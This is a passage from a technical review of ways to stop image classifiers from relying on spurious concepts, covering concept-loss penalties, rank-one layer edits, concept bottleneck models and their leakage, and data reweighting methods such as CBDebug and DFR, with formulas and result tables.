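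replaces $L_o$ in the concept loss. Its gradient is $2(f_l(x) - \bar P)$, where $\bar P$ is the mean of the centres. The concept loss is therefore zero when an image differs from the centre of its class only in ways unrelated to the concept. As training changes the activations, the prototypes move gradually towards the new cluster centres.

With prototypes, the concept loss no longer involves the layers after $l$. It changes the activations, while RR-ClArC keeps them fixed and changes how later layers use them. The formula also has a gap, because the centres of two classes can lie far apart along the colour direction while every image stays close to its own centre. We therefore need to rely mostly on experiments to judge how well the method works.

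Gupta and colleagues ran them on three sets of handwritten digits. In ColorMNIST, each digit has its own colour in training, and the test reverses the colours. In TextureMNIST, each digit has its own texture in training, and the textures are random in the test. DecoyMNIST has the grey patches described above. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, where guessing would give about 10. CDEP is another penalty on the importance of pixels.

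| Method | ColorMNIST | DecoyMNIST | TextureMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.1 | 52.8 | 11.2 |
| Pixel penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.1 | 99.0 | 11.4 |
| CDEP | 31.0 | 97.2 | 10.2 |
| Concept loss, no teacher | 27.0 | 87.5 | 38.7 |
| Concept loss with teacher | 41.8 | 98.6 | 48.8 |
| Concept loss with teacher and pixel penalty | 50.9 | 99.0 | 56.6 |

Pixel penalties are enough when the model relies on a patch in a corner, and the concept loss has no advantage there. They don't help when it relies on texture, where the concept loss brings a large gain. For colour, even the best accuracy is about 51%, on digits that a simple network normally classifies with well over 90% accuracy, so the student probably still relies on colour a good deal.

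The prototypes and the teacher both contributed to the result for colour. With the teacher but without prototypes, accuracy was 30.9%. The teacher also has to have learned the concept. When Gupta and colleagues replaced DINO with a small network trained on digits, 90% of which had the biased colours, the student reached only 23.2%, less than with no teacher. With a teacher trained only on grey digits, it reached 23.6%.

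The gain was smaller on photographs. A network was trained to tell women from men using mostly young women and old men, then tested on old women and young men. Concept Distillation raised its accuracy from 56.9% to 63%. Gupta and colleagues also used the method on a network that splits a photograph into surface colour and lighting. Training the colour output to ignore changes in lighting reduced its mean squared error from 0.066 to 0.052.

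### Rewriting a layer with one example

Both penalties need training data and many small steps. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to change one layer in a single edit, sometimes using only one picture. The method is adapted from one that David Bau and colleagues built for image generators.

The method treats a layer as a table that one can look things up in. At each location in an image, the layer receives a list of activations, the key $k$, and multiplies it by its weights $W$ to produce the value $Wk$. Suppose a classifier fails to recognise vehicles on snowy roads. One would then like the key for "snowy road", $k^*$, to produce the value that an ordinary road produces, $v^*$. The simplest change to the weights that achieves this is

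$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,k^{*\top}}{\lVert k^* \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k^*$ gives exactly $v^*$. For any other key $u$, the output changes by $(v^* - Wk^*)(k^* \cdot u)/\lVert k^* \rVert^2$, so only keys at right angles to $k^*$ keep their old values. This change to the weights is called a rank-one update because the added matrix is the product of one column and one row. *SALVE* (2025) uses a rank-one update on the last layer of an image classifier to suppress a whole class.

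Take a layer with two activations, (road, snow), which it passes on unchanged. To make snow count as road, we want (0, 1) to produce (1, 0). The update gives

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

An ordinary road, (1, 0), still produces (1, 0), and a snowy road now does too. But no input can produce "snow" any more, so a later layer that recognises skiing by the snow will fail.

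The version that Santurkar and colleagues use limits this kind of damage to other keys:

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}d)^\top, \qquad C = \sum_i k_i k_i^\top$$

The vector $d$ is the main direction of the keys for the concept, and the sum runs over the keys of other images. An optimiser finds the column $\Lambda$ that brings the new outputs closest to the desired values. The factor $C^{-1}$ is included because, of all the directions $u$ with $u \cdot d = 1$, the one proportional to $C^{-1}d$ has the smallest total overlap $\sum_i (u \cdot k_i)^2$ with the other keys. As in LEACE, one direction is used to detect the concept, here $C^{-1}d$, and the output changes along another, here $\Lambda$.

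For the snow edit, Santurkar and colleagues marked the road in an ImageNet photograph of a police van and replaced it with a snow texture. They took the keys from the snowy copy and the values from the original. The edited VGG16 made significantly fewer errors on real photographs of vehicles in snow, including vehicles of other classes. Fine-tuning on the same picture did not help. On 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow, the edited network made only three more errors, which lowered its accuracy from 92.27% to 91.05%. Santurkar and colleagues still advise against the edit if snow is essential for recognizing some class. *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (2025) instead subtracts the effect of snow from the representation, which gives an improvement of 10–20% over the unedited classifier on snowy scenes.

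The second example was a truly spurious concept, the written word "iPod". A piece of paper with this word on it makes the image model CLIP classify a teapot as an iPod. Editing the model so that the written word has the same value as a blank area corrected all of these errors. Fine-tuning also corrected many, but it either made the model associate the word with the class of the training picture or lowered the model's accuracy on real iPods.

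In a larger test, a program altered one concept throughout a dataset, for example by giving all vehicles wooden wheels. An edit based on three pictures of one class often reduced the errors on other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning improved accuracy on the class in the pictures but typically caused more errors than it corrected on other classes.

### Choosing the layer automatically

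Santurkar and colleagues had to choose a layer by trial on validation images, whereas *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) calculates which layer to edit. It also restricts the method to cues in the network's training data. A network trained on these cues already produces the right values for clean images, so the edit only has to redirect the keys of corrupted images. The keys of corrupted images are also part of $C$, unlike those of a kind of scene that was absent from training.

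The user supplies a corrupted image $\tilde x$ and a cleaned copy $x$. The program moves from $\tilde x$ to $x$ in small steps and adds up how much each activation in each layer contributed to the change in the output. These contributions sum to $f(x) - f(\tilde x)$ in every layer, so the program can compare layers of different sizes. It weights the contributions by the direction of the possible edit, $C^{-1}k^*$, and edits the layer with the highest score. It then recalculates the scores and edits again, until the two outputs are close enough or the network has lost more overall accuracy than the user allows.

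Yang and colleagues added a pattern to some training images of one class in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They also used skin images in which coloured patches appear only next to benign lesions. The table compares accuracy on images of the affected class without and with the pattern or patches. A network that ignores these cues should score the same on both. The edits used one cleaned image for CIFAR-10 and ten for the skin images, and the other corrections used 20.

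| Method | CIFAR-10, no pattern | CIFAR-10, pattern | Skin, no patch | Skin, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 94.4 | 100.0 | 61.5 | 87.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 89.0 | 99.6 | 53.0 | 64.5 |
| Projection | 16.9 | 17.1 | – | – |
| Augmentative version | 76.8 | 79.3 | 54.5 | 59.5 |
| Edit of the last layer | 96.7 | 98.9 | 60.0 | 64.5 |
| Edit of the chosen layers | 94.3 | 96.2 | 61.0 | 62.5 |

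With 20 cleaned images, the edit narrowed the gap on CIFAR-10 to 0.1 points. On the skin images, the network got no better at recognising benign lesions without a patch, and only lost the extra accuracy that the patch had given it on the others. The more dangerous mistake would be to call a malignant lesion benign because of a nearby patch, which these figures don't measure.

In a test with planted triggers, Yang and colleagues trained a network to give a fixed wrong answer whenever a certain pattern appeared. On CIFAR-10, the pattern produced that answer 99.9% of the time. Editing the network with one cleaned image, a copy with the pattern removed, cut this to 1.3% with almost no loss of overall accuracy. On ImageNet, the rate fell from 87.2% to 1.6%, but overall accuracy also fell by 2.3 points. They did not compare the method with RR-ClArC. The method needs cleaned copies, which for the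 skin images meant covering each patch by hand with skin from elsewhere in the picture. Making such copies would be much harder for a cue like gender in a portrait.

### Satisfying the penalty without giving up the concept

A penalty measures a network's reliance on a concept along only one direction and only at the training images. The network can still use the concept in at least three ways after training reduces the penalty to zero.

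Training can reduce the model's sensitivity along a concept's direction without making the model rely less on the concept, because the earlier layers can move the concept to a different direction. Suppose all layers of the two-number classifier are trainable. The earlier layers could change the activations from (shape, watermark) to (shape + 2 × watermark, 0), and the output weights could become (1, 0). The sensitivity along (0, 1) would then be zero, but the output for every image would be unchanged. Dreyer and colleagues prevent this by freezing the earlier layers.

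Freezing doesn't help if the layer already represents the concept twice. For example, a third activation might also rise by 1 when a watermark is present, but have no effect on the output yet. A classifier needs only one of the two activations to detect watermarks, so its CAV may be (0, 1, 0). Training with the penalty can then shift the weight of 2 from the second activation to the third, and the model again relies on the watermark as much as before. The pattern CAV includes both activations, because both rise with the watermark, so the same shift would not reduce its penalty. This may partly explain why RR-ClArC worked so much better with pattern CAVs.

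Neither precaution prevents the third way. Let $t$ be the watermark activation, which is 0 or 1 in the training images, and let the later layers compute shape + $2(3t^2 - 2t^3)$. The slope with respect to $t$ is zero at $t = 0$ and at $t = 1$, so the penalty is zero on every training image, but adding a watermark still raises the output by 2. Only comparing the outputs with and without the watermark would reveal this.

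If a concept's direction moves during training, the natural remedy is to recompute the CAV. In an appendix to *Concept Distillation*, Gupta and colleagues tried this on ColorMNIST, where the layers that produce the activations keep changing. In the first 200 steps, the concept loss fell to 9% of its initial value. When they then computed a new CAV, the loss rose to 19%, so the old CAV had captured only about half of the remaining sensitivity. The concept seems to have moved somewhat, though some of the rise may be due to chance differences between the two CAVs, since each update also trains a new translation from teacher to student. Accuracy differed by less than 0.3% between fixed and updated CAVs, and Gupta and colleagues kept them fixed.

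The evidence of a gap between explanation and behaviour is stronger for penalties on pixels. In Dreyer and colleagues' timestamp experiment, the pixel penalty reduced the timestamp's share of VGG-16's heatmaps from 19.6% to 6.8%, while RR-ClArC reduced it to 8.7%. But on images with a timestamp, the network with the pixel penalty was 49.6% accurate, compared with 62.6% for RR-ClArC.

Dembinsky and colleagues studied this gap systematically by placing pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and adding one of three cues: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. Penalties on the pixel gradients increased the share of the explanation that fell on the clothes by up to 14 percentage points on average, but increased accuracy on images with random cues by at most 1.6 points. That figure is optimistic because they chose the strength of each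 penalty by its accuracy on those same images. The explanations improved most when the explanation method was closely related to the gradient in the penalty, and less when it covered or altered parts of the image.

These results concern pixel gradients and may not hold for CAVs, but concept sensitivity is open to the same doubt. In the X-ray experiment, RR-ClArC reduced VGG-16's average sensitivity to brightness by 92%, but it had trained the network to reduce that sensitivity, so the rise in accuracy on brightened X-rays is better evidence. Dembinsky and colleagues also tested the network more directly, by showing it images that contain the cue but no clothes and counting how often it still gives the answer that the cue predicts. The same check would work for a network corrected with RR-ClArC, at least where the concept can appear without the object, as a timestamp can.

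## Building concepts into the architecture

After training with a penalty, a network may still use a concept in ways that the penalty doesn't measure. A concept bottleneck model leaves less room for this because it first predicts a list of named concepts and then computes its answer from them alone. A user can see and change how much each concept counts. This works as intended only if each predicted value represents its own concept and nothing else.

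### Predicting through concepts

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models under that name in 2020. The model has two parts. A concept predictor $g$ turns an input $x$, such as a photograph of a bird, into values for concepts such as wing shape and eye colour. A label predictor $h$ then computes the class from these values:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = h(\hat c)$$

Training requires images labelled with their concepts as well as their class, and there are three ways to do it. In independent training, $g$ learns from the images and their concept labels, while $h$ learns from the true concept values and never sees a prediction. In sequential training, $g$ learns first, and $h$ then learns from the predictions of $g$, including the wrong ones. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

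$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\hat y, y) + \lambda_c \sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}(\hat c_i, c_i)$$

so errors in the class also affect how $g$ computes the concepts.

The bottleneck can greatly reduce accuracy. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. A network without a bottleneck identified 91.9% of the birds. The jointly trained bottleneck model identified 70.8% and the independently trained one 63.9%, although both predicted 95.6% of the concepts correctly.

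In return, a user can correct a concept while the model is in use. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) gives the example of a radiologist who notices that the model has missed a lesion. The radiologist marks the lesion as present, $h$ recomputes the answer, and the diagnosis may change from benign to malignant. But this correction doesn't change $g$ or $h$, so the model may miss the same kind of lesion in the next patient.

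Correcting concept values also doesn't help when the values are right but the model uses them wrongly. If the two-number classifier were a concept bottleneck model, a user looking at a misclassified class B image with a watermark would find nothing to correct, because both concept values are true. The error comes from the label predictor's weight of 2 on the watermark, which only an edit to the model can change.

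### Making an ordinary network respond to corrections

Correcting concepts doesn't require a special architecture. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, do it in ordinary networks, using concept labels only for a small validation set. They first train a probe $q$ on this set to predict the concepts from the activations $z$ of an intermediate layer. When a user supplies concept values $c'$, the program looks for new activations that agree with these values but stay close to the old ones:

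$$z' = \arg\min_{\tilde z}\; \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}\big(q(\tilde z), c'\big) + d(z, \tilde z)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two sets of activations. The remaining layers, again written $h$, then compute the answer from $z'$. Laguna and colleagues define a network's "intervenability" as the average amount by which such corrections reduce the task loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(h(z), y) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(h(z'), y)\big]$$

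The correction can have no effect on the output even if the probe is perfect. Suppose the earlier layer has activations $a_1 = q + n$ and $a_2 = n$, where $q$ now stands for the concept and $n$ for noise. The best probe computes $a_1 - a_2 = q$. The smallest change that raises this by 1 adds 0.5 to $a_1$ and subtracts 0.5 from $a_2$. If the remaining layers compute $a_1 + a_2$, the two changes cancel and the output stays the same.

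Laguna and colleagues therefore fine-tune the remaining layers to give the right answer from the corrected activations by minimising $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(h(z'), y)$. They freeze the earlier layers, so the probe stays valid. On synthetic data, corrections still helped when the validation set had only 50 examples.

The clearest benefit was on chest X-rays. Correcting concepts did not improve an ordinary network's answers until the network was fine-tuned. It then helped more than it did in a concept bottleneck model. The fine-tuned network was also slightly better without any corrections. Laguna and colleagues reported an AUROC (the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.808 for the fine-tuned network, 0.789 for the original and 0.765 for the concept bottleneck model. However, corrections are unusually powerful in this task because the network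 had to predict whether a radiologist's report contained any finding, and the concepts were the 13 other labels from the same report. Correcting all of them almost reveals the answer.

Fine-tuning for intervenability makes a lasting change to the network, but it doesn't remove a spurious concept, because it rewards the network for using whatever concepts are on the list. If "watermark" is on the list and predicts the class in the validation set, the network may come to rely on it more.

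### Adding a bottleneck to a trained network

The original concept bottleneck models need concept labels for every training image, which few datasets have. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2023) avoid this requirement by adding the bottleneck after training. They keep the trained network up to a late layer, whose activations $f(x)$ they call the embedding. They then compute a CAV $v_i$ for each concept, usually from 50 images with the concept and 50 without. These images can come from another dataset. With CLIP, which maps images and text into the same space, the embedding of the word "stripes" can replace the CAV for stripes, so no concept images are needed.

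The value of concept $i$ is the length of the embedding's projection onto its vector, in units of that vector:

$$\hat c_i = \frac{f(x) \cdot v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert^2}$$

A linear classifier then computes a score for each class from these values. Its training minimises the task loss plus a penalty on the weights $w$,

$$\frac{\lambda}{N K}\big(\alpha \lVert w \rVert_1 + (1 - \alpha) \lVert w \rVert_2^2\big)$$

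where $N$ is the number of concepts and $K$ the number of classes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.99, so the first term dominates and pushes many weights to zero. The result is a short list of concepts for each class. For "rose", the largest weights were on "flower", "thorns" and "red".

How much accuracy a model loses this way depends on the concepts. With 170 everyday concepts that Abid and colleagues collected, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 77.7% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and from 70.1% to 52.0% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. With just eight concepts that dermatologists use, the AUROC of a skin lesion classifier fell only slightly, from 0.963 to 0.947.

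An optional residual part makes up for missing concepts. It is a second linear classifier that takes the whole embedding as input and adds its scores to the bottleneck's. Yuksekgonul and colleagues train it last, with the concept weights fixed, so that it learns only what the concepts don't explain. It raised accuracy to 87.1% on CIFAR-10 and 68.0% on CIFAR-100. But the embedding may also contain the watermark, and the residual part has no named weight for it that a user could delete.

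### Editing the model by deleting a weight

An edit to a post-hoc bottleneck can be as simple as changing one number. If the training photographs of tables all contain dogs, the class "table" will probably have a large weight on "dog". Setting this weight to zero changes the score for "table" on every later image, but other classes can still use "dog".

The deletion also lowers the scores of the edited class in general, which puts it at a disadvantage against the others. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore tried rescaling the class's remaining positive weights to restore their original total:

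$$\tilde w_i = w_i \left(1 + \frac{\lVert w_{\text{deleted}} \rVert_1}{\lVert w_{\text{kept}} \rVert_1}\right)$$

In the two-number classifier, deleting the watermark's weight changes the weights from (1, 2) to (1, 0), and rescaling then makes them (3, 0). With one output and a threshold at zero, rescaling doesn't change any answers, but it can when the model picks the highest-scoring of several classes.

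They tested both edits on MetaShift, a collection of photographs grouped by what else is in the picture. Each model distinguished five kinds of object. One kind always appeared with the same thing in the training photographs, such as tables with dogs, but with something different in the test photographs, such as cats. The table gives the average accuracy over ten such settings, in per cent.

| Model | Unedited | Weight deleted | Deleted and rescaled | Fine-tuned on the new kind of photograph |
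|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without residual part | 65.6 | 68.6 | 75.0 | 85.9 |
| With residual part | 65.7 | 67.2 | 71.3 | 86.1 |

Without the residual part, deleting and rescaling achieved almost half the gain of fine-tuning and needed no images. Deletion alone lowered accuracy in three of the ten settings, while deletion with rescaling never did. Each class had 50 test images, and nearly all the individual results are multiples of 1/50, so the figures appear to cover only the class whose companion changed.

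In this experiment, Yuksekgonul and colleagues knew which concept to delete. In a second experiment, they left the choice to 30 volunteers who worked in machine learning. For each of nine models, the volunteers saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for one class and removed those they thought would make the model less accurate on other photographs. They did not know what was wrong with the training data and did not see the models' accuracy until the end. On average, they removed 3.65 concepts per model in 34 seconds.

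The volunteers' choices raised accuracy on the affected class from 62.0% to 71.9%. Removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it slightly, to 60.4%, while using a program that chose concepts with the test data raised it to 74.0%. Every volunteer improved the average over the nine models, but only eight volunteers improved all nine. Results varied widely between models. For keyboards that had always appeared with cats, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 78.7%, but for televisions next to fireplaces it rose only from 42.0% to 45.9%. The average accuracy over all five classes, calculated from the published results, rose from 80.3% to 82.2%, so the edits did little damage to the other four classes.

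The residual part mattered less here than in the first experiment. Models with it gained 9.4 percentage points from the volunteers' edits, while models without it gained 9.9.

### When a deletion disables the class

A later test on MetaShift went much worse for linear models. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, deleted the spurious concepts in six of these settings, without rescaling. They compared a sparse linear model with their own design, which uses an average of ten concepts per class, as the linear model did, but replaces each weight with a curve:

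$$\text{score}_k(c) = b_k + \sum_i s_{ki}(c_i)$$

To find the curves, they train gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They then use the Hoeffding decomposition to split the resulting function into parts that each depend on one concept. The full decomposition also has parts for combinations of concepts, but each of these may contain only what no smaller combination can express, which makes the decomposition unique. Bénard and colleagues proved that a concept then has no part in the score if it adds no information about the class beyond the other concepts, as long as no concept's value can be determined exactly from the others.

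Linear models lack this property, as a small example from the paper shows. A concept $c_1$ ranges from 0 to 1. The correct score is 0 until $c_1$ reaches 0.5, then rises in a straight line to 5. A second concept, $c_2$, falls from 1 to 0 as $c_1$ rises from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 0. It has no influence of its own on the score. But a linear model gives $c_2$ a large weight, because a straight line in $c_1$ alone can't reproduce the bend, while $10c_1 + 5c_2 - 5$ reproduces the score exactly, apart from noise. If a user later deletes $c_2$ as irrelevant, the model's score at $c_1 = 0$ drops from 0 to −5.

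The table shows percentage accuracy on MetaShift before and after the deletions. The first two rows come from the same setting, in which beds appeared with cats in training and with dogs in the test.

| Accuracy on | Linear, before | Linear, after | Hoeffding, before | Hoeffding, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beds | 78 | 0 | 87 | 82 |
| All five classes, same setting | 90.6 | 76.4 | 91.2 | 91.2 |
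| All five classes, average of six settings | 85.0 | 78.1 | 84.8 | 83.1 |

After Bénard and colleagues deleted "cat", the linear model no longer recognised any beds. They conclude that it had relied completely on cats. A simpler explanation is that the scores for "bed" were then too low to exceed those of any other class, even when the remaining concepts clearly indicated a bed. The same edit raised accuracy on keyboards from 92% to 98%, which would make sense if the model had stopped mistaking them for beds. The models also used few concepts, so each one contributed more to the score. Bénard and colleagues note that a post-hoc bottleneck for CIFAR-10 had about 50 concepts per class in an earlier replication. Since they did not rescale the remaining weights, their result doesn't contradict the best one from 2023.

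The deletions harmed the Hoeffding model much less, but they did not improve it either. Perhaps it had hardly relied on the companion animals, or could still detect them through other concepts.

### Concept leakage

A model can detect a deleted concept through the others because of concept leakage, which means that a concept's predicted value carries information other than the concept. Suppose the concept predictor adds half the watermark value to the shape value. A class A image with a watermark then has the values (1.5, 1), and a class B image with one has (−0.5, 1). In both cases the shape value still has the right sign, so a test of concept accuracy on these images finds no fault. With weights of 1 and 1.5, the label predictor computes

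$$(\text{shape} + 0.5 \times \text{watermark}) + 1.5 \times \text{watermark} = \text{shape} + 2 \times \text{watermark}$$

which is the same output as before. Now a user deletes "watermark". The output becomes shape + 0.5 × watermark, so a quarter of the watermark's influence remains, though the only concept still listed is "shape". The class B image with the very prominent watermark, whose true values are (−1, 3), has an output of 0.5, and the model still misclassifies it.

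Leakage can also make a deletion remove too much, if the "watermark" value contains information about shape. It makes corrections of single predictions less reliable too, because replacing a predicted concept value with the true one discards any extra information that the label predictor had learned to use. This may be why using true concept values lowered the accuracy of post-hoc bottlenecks in one of Laguna and colleagues' synthetic tests, where the concept list was incomplete.

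The CUB results suggest that leakage is common. Joint training was almost seven points more accurate on species than independent training and equally accurate on concepts, so the additional information was probably in the exact concept values. Galliamov and colleagues measured leakage more directly, using an existing score for impurities within single concepts. The jointly trained model scored 4.7, which rose to 16.3 when they left out the half of the concepts most useful for identifying species. A model with too few concepts evidently encodes more additional information in the remaining ones.

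Their remedy is to limit how much the concept values reveal about the image. Mutual information, $I(A; B)$, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. With $X$ for the image, $Z$ for the network's internal representation, $C$ for the concepts and $Y$ for the class, training maximises

$$I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) - \beta\, I(X; C)$$

The first two terms keep the concepts informative, and the third penalises any other information they carry about the image. Galliamov and colleagues use estimates because exact values are hard to compute.

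With one version of this objective, the jointly trained model's impurity score on CUB fell from 4.7 to 2.0, and its accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.7%. The model also responded better to corrections. Galliamov and colleagues replaced more and more groups of concepts with their true values, and the accuracy averaged over all the steps was 65.6% with the objective, compared with 54.4% without it. Without the objective, accuracy sometimes fell as they corrected more concepts.

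It isn't clear that the method works for the reason Galliamov and colleagues give. In some cases, the concepts in ordinary models contained less information about the image than the concepts in models trained to limit that information. Their suggested explanation is that ordinary models discard useful information along with the rest. The experiments also tested only corrections of single predictions, so they don't show whether the method makes deleting a concept more reliable.

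Bénard and colleagues address leakage from one concept into another. They added irrelevant concepts to the list, computing their values from those of real concepts plus noise, and measured what share of the concepts each model chose were these noisy copies. On the Waterbirds bird photographs, copies made up 86% of the linear model's concepts and 6% of the Hoeffding model's. On ImageNet, the shares were 69% and 15%. Bénard and colleagues acknowledge that the Hoeffding model does not protect against concept values that contain information about the class from outside the concept list.

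### Concept predictions on altered images

Whether an edit to the label predictor works also depends on how well the concept predictor handles new kinds of images. Deleting the concept "water" from a bird classifier achieves little if the concept predictor detects "webbed feet" partly by the water around them.

Huang, Lai and Yue, in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, tested this by masking the backgrounds of photographs. On CUB, an ordinary concept bottleneck model's accuracy on concepts fell only from 90.8% to 85.3%, but its accuracy on species fell from 65.3% to 36.0%. On AwA2, a set of animal photographs, concept accuracy fell from 93.3% to 90.2% and species accuracy from 75.4% to 45.2%. The label predictor may have used background information that had leaked into the concept values. But small errors in many concepts can also lead to a wrong species prediction, and the network had not been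 trained on masked images.

Huang and colleagues suspect that the features behind each concept are poorly organised. A convolutional network has many filters, each responding to some pattern in the image, and the filters that support one concept may also support others or be scattered among unrelated filters. They sort the filters into groups and add a training penalty that makes activations more similar within a group than between groups. With masked backgrounds, this raised species accuracy from 36.0% to 40.2% on CUB and from 45.2% to 54.2% on AwA2, though each figure comes from a single training run. Concept accuracy barely changed, which supports their argument that it is a poor guide to how a model will behave on new images.

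Noise, blur and other image faults cause larger changes. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) tested three CLIP-based models, including a post-hoc bottleneck, on images with ten types of corruption. At the highest severity, the post-hoc bottleneck's accuracy, averaged over the ten types, fell from 72% to 32% on ImageNet and from 78% to 29% on CUB. The highest-valued concept changed in 82% of the ImageNet images and 89% of the CUB images. The CLIP embeddings changed much less, with an average cosine similarity of 0.72 or more between clean and corrupted versions. Many concepts have similar values, so a moderate shift in the embedding can reorder them.

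A plain linear classifier on the same embeddings was more accurate than all three bottleneck models on both clean and corrupted images, so the bottlenecks made the models easier to inspect but did not make them more robust.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much each concept's value changed when images were corrupted, removed the least stable concepts, and retrained the label predictor on clean images. At medium severity, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet and by 1.8 to 9.5 on CUB, while random selections of the same size never helped. This recovers only part of the accuracy lost to corruption, and a stable concept can still be spurious, such as a watermark that is easy to recognise in a blurred photograph.

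### Retraining after a deletion

Deleting concepts can't teach a model to use better ones. Bénard and colleagues removed all background concepts from a Hoeffding model trained on Waterbirds. Its accuracy on landbirds over water rose from 58.0% to 97.7%, but its accuracy on waterbirds over land fell from 34.9% to 11.7% because it predicted "landbird" far too often. When they retrained the model using only concepts about the birds themselves, accuracy was higher than the original model's in both groups, at 68.1% and 41.3% respectively.

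A model retrained on the same biased data can learn the spurious cue again through other concepts. Enouen and Galhotra saw this in a post-hoc bottleneck for Waterbirds. After concepts such as "beach" and "forest" were deleted, ordinary retraining gave large weights to "water" and "bamboo".

Their method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to correct the training data. The model's own values for these concepts show roughly which images contain the cue. CBDebug trains a second classifier to distinguish the real pairs of concept values and class labels from pairs in which the labels have been shuffled. If this classifier gives a pair a probability $\eta$ of being shuffled, the image receives the weight

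$$u = \frac{\eta}{1 - \eta}$$

Pairs that are rare in the real data but common after shuffling get large weights. In the thousand watermark images from the first section, each of the 490 images in a common group would ideally get a weight of 0.51, and each of the ten in a rare group a weight of 25. Each of the four groups then has a total weight of 250, and the watermark no longer predicts the class. Because a few heavily weighted images can make training unstable, CBDebug also adds spurious concepts to images with low weights, for example by blending a picture of bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on water.

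Six people chose the concepts to delete. The table shows the resulting worst-group accuracy, in percent. PIP-Net is a bottleneck model whose concepts are typical image patches instead of words.

| Model and data | Original | Concepts deleted | Deleted, ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 79.4 |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 57.3 |
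| Post-hoc bottleneck, Waterbirds | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 51.9 |
| Post-hoc bottleneck, MetaShift | 84.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 89.3 |

Deletion alone helped PIP-Net slightly but harmed the post-hoc bottlenecks. Enouen and Galhotra attribute the difference to the number of concepts, which was between 100 and 200 in PIP-Net and about 10 to 30 in the others. CBDebug had the best result in three of the four rows. For the post-hoc bottleneck on Waterbirds, the weights without the added concepts did better than CBDebug, at 55.6%, but the results for this model varied by about 15 points between sessions.

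A language model can also choose which concepts to delete. Using a language model's choices, CBDebug raised a post-hoc bottleneck's worst-group accuracy on celebrity portraits from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average group accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. Deleting a single weight can remove "stripes" for horses and keep it for zebras, but CBDebug can't do this because it treats a deleted concept as spurious for every class.

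## Using explanations to change the training data

CBDebug gives extra weight to images in which the class appears without the spurious concept, or the concept without the class. The same idea works for ordinary networks. Developers can also remove misleading examples, for instance by filtering the preference data for a language model. Two well-known methods rebalance the data using only group labels, without any explanation. Developers can use explanations to get these labels, or to help create images the dataset lacks.

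### Deep Feature Reweighting

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) assumes that a biased network has already learned the valid features, and that the fault lies only in how its last layer weights them. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this assumption on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% on the same birds against a plain grey background. It could evidently recognise the birds, although much of this ability may have come from pretraining on ImageNet.

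A harsher test used a network without pretraining. The top half of each image showed a simple digit, and the bottom half showed a picture that was harder to recognise. When the top digit predicted the class perfectly in training, worst-group accuracy fell to 0%. A new linear classifier trained on the network's activations could still identify the lower picture well if it was a digit or a piece of clothing. For cars and trucks, it could identify them well only if the top digit had been misleading in at least a few training images.

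DFR first trains the network as usual. It then assembles a set $\hat D$ with equally many images from each group, freezes every layer except the last, and retrains that layer on $\hat D$ by logistic regression:

$$\min_{w,\,b} \sum_{i \in \hat D} \ln\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot f(x_i) + b)}\right)$$

Here $f(x_i)$ stands for the activations that enter the last layer, and $y_i$ is 1 for class A and −1 for class B. In the two-number classifier, the activations are fine but the weights (1, 2) are wrong. With ten images from each of the four groups, watermarks are equally common in both classes, so the best weight for the watermark is 0.

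The smallest group determines the size of $\hat D$. With ten images in each rare group, DFR can use only 40 of the 1,000 images. Delzer and Bender had eight images per group, 32 in total, and took them from the network's training data. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so the loss started close to zero and retraining hardly changed the weights.

Kirichenko and colleagues recommend using images that the network has not seen, which they found worked significantly better. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes the requirement as "a small dataset unaffected by spurious features". Delzer and Bender had no images to spare, and acknowledge that this probably made DFR less effective. DFR did well on their follicle images, where $\hat D$ had 93 images per group and the network initially got only 81.6% of them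 right.

### Group Distributionally Robust Optimization

Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Group DRO) uses all the training data but changes the objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images. Group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

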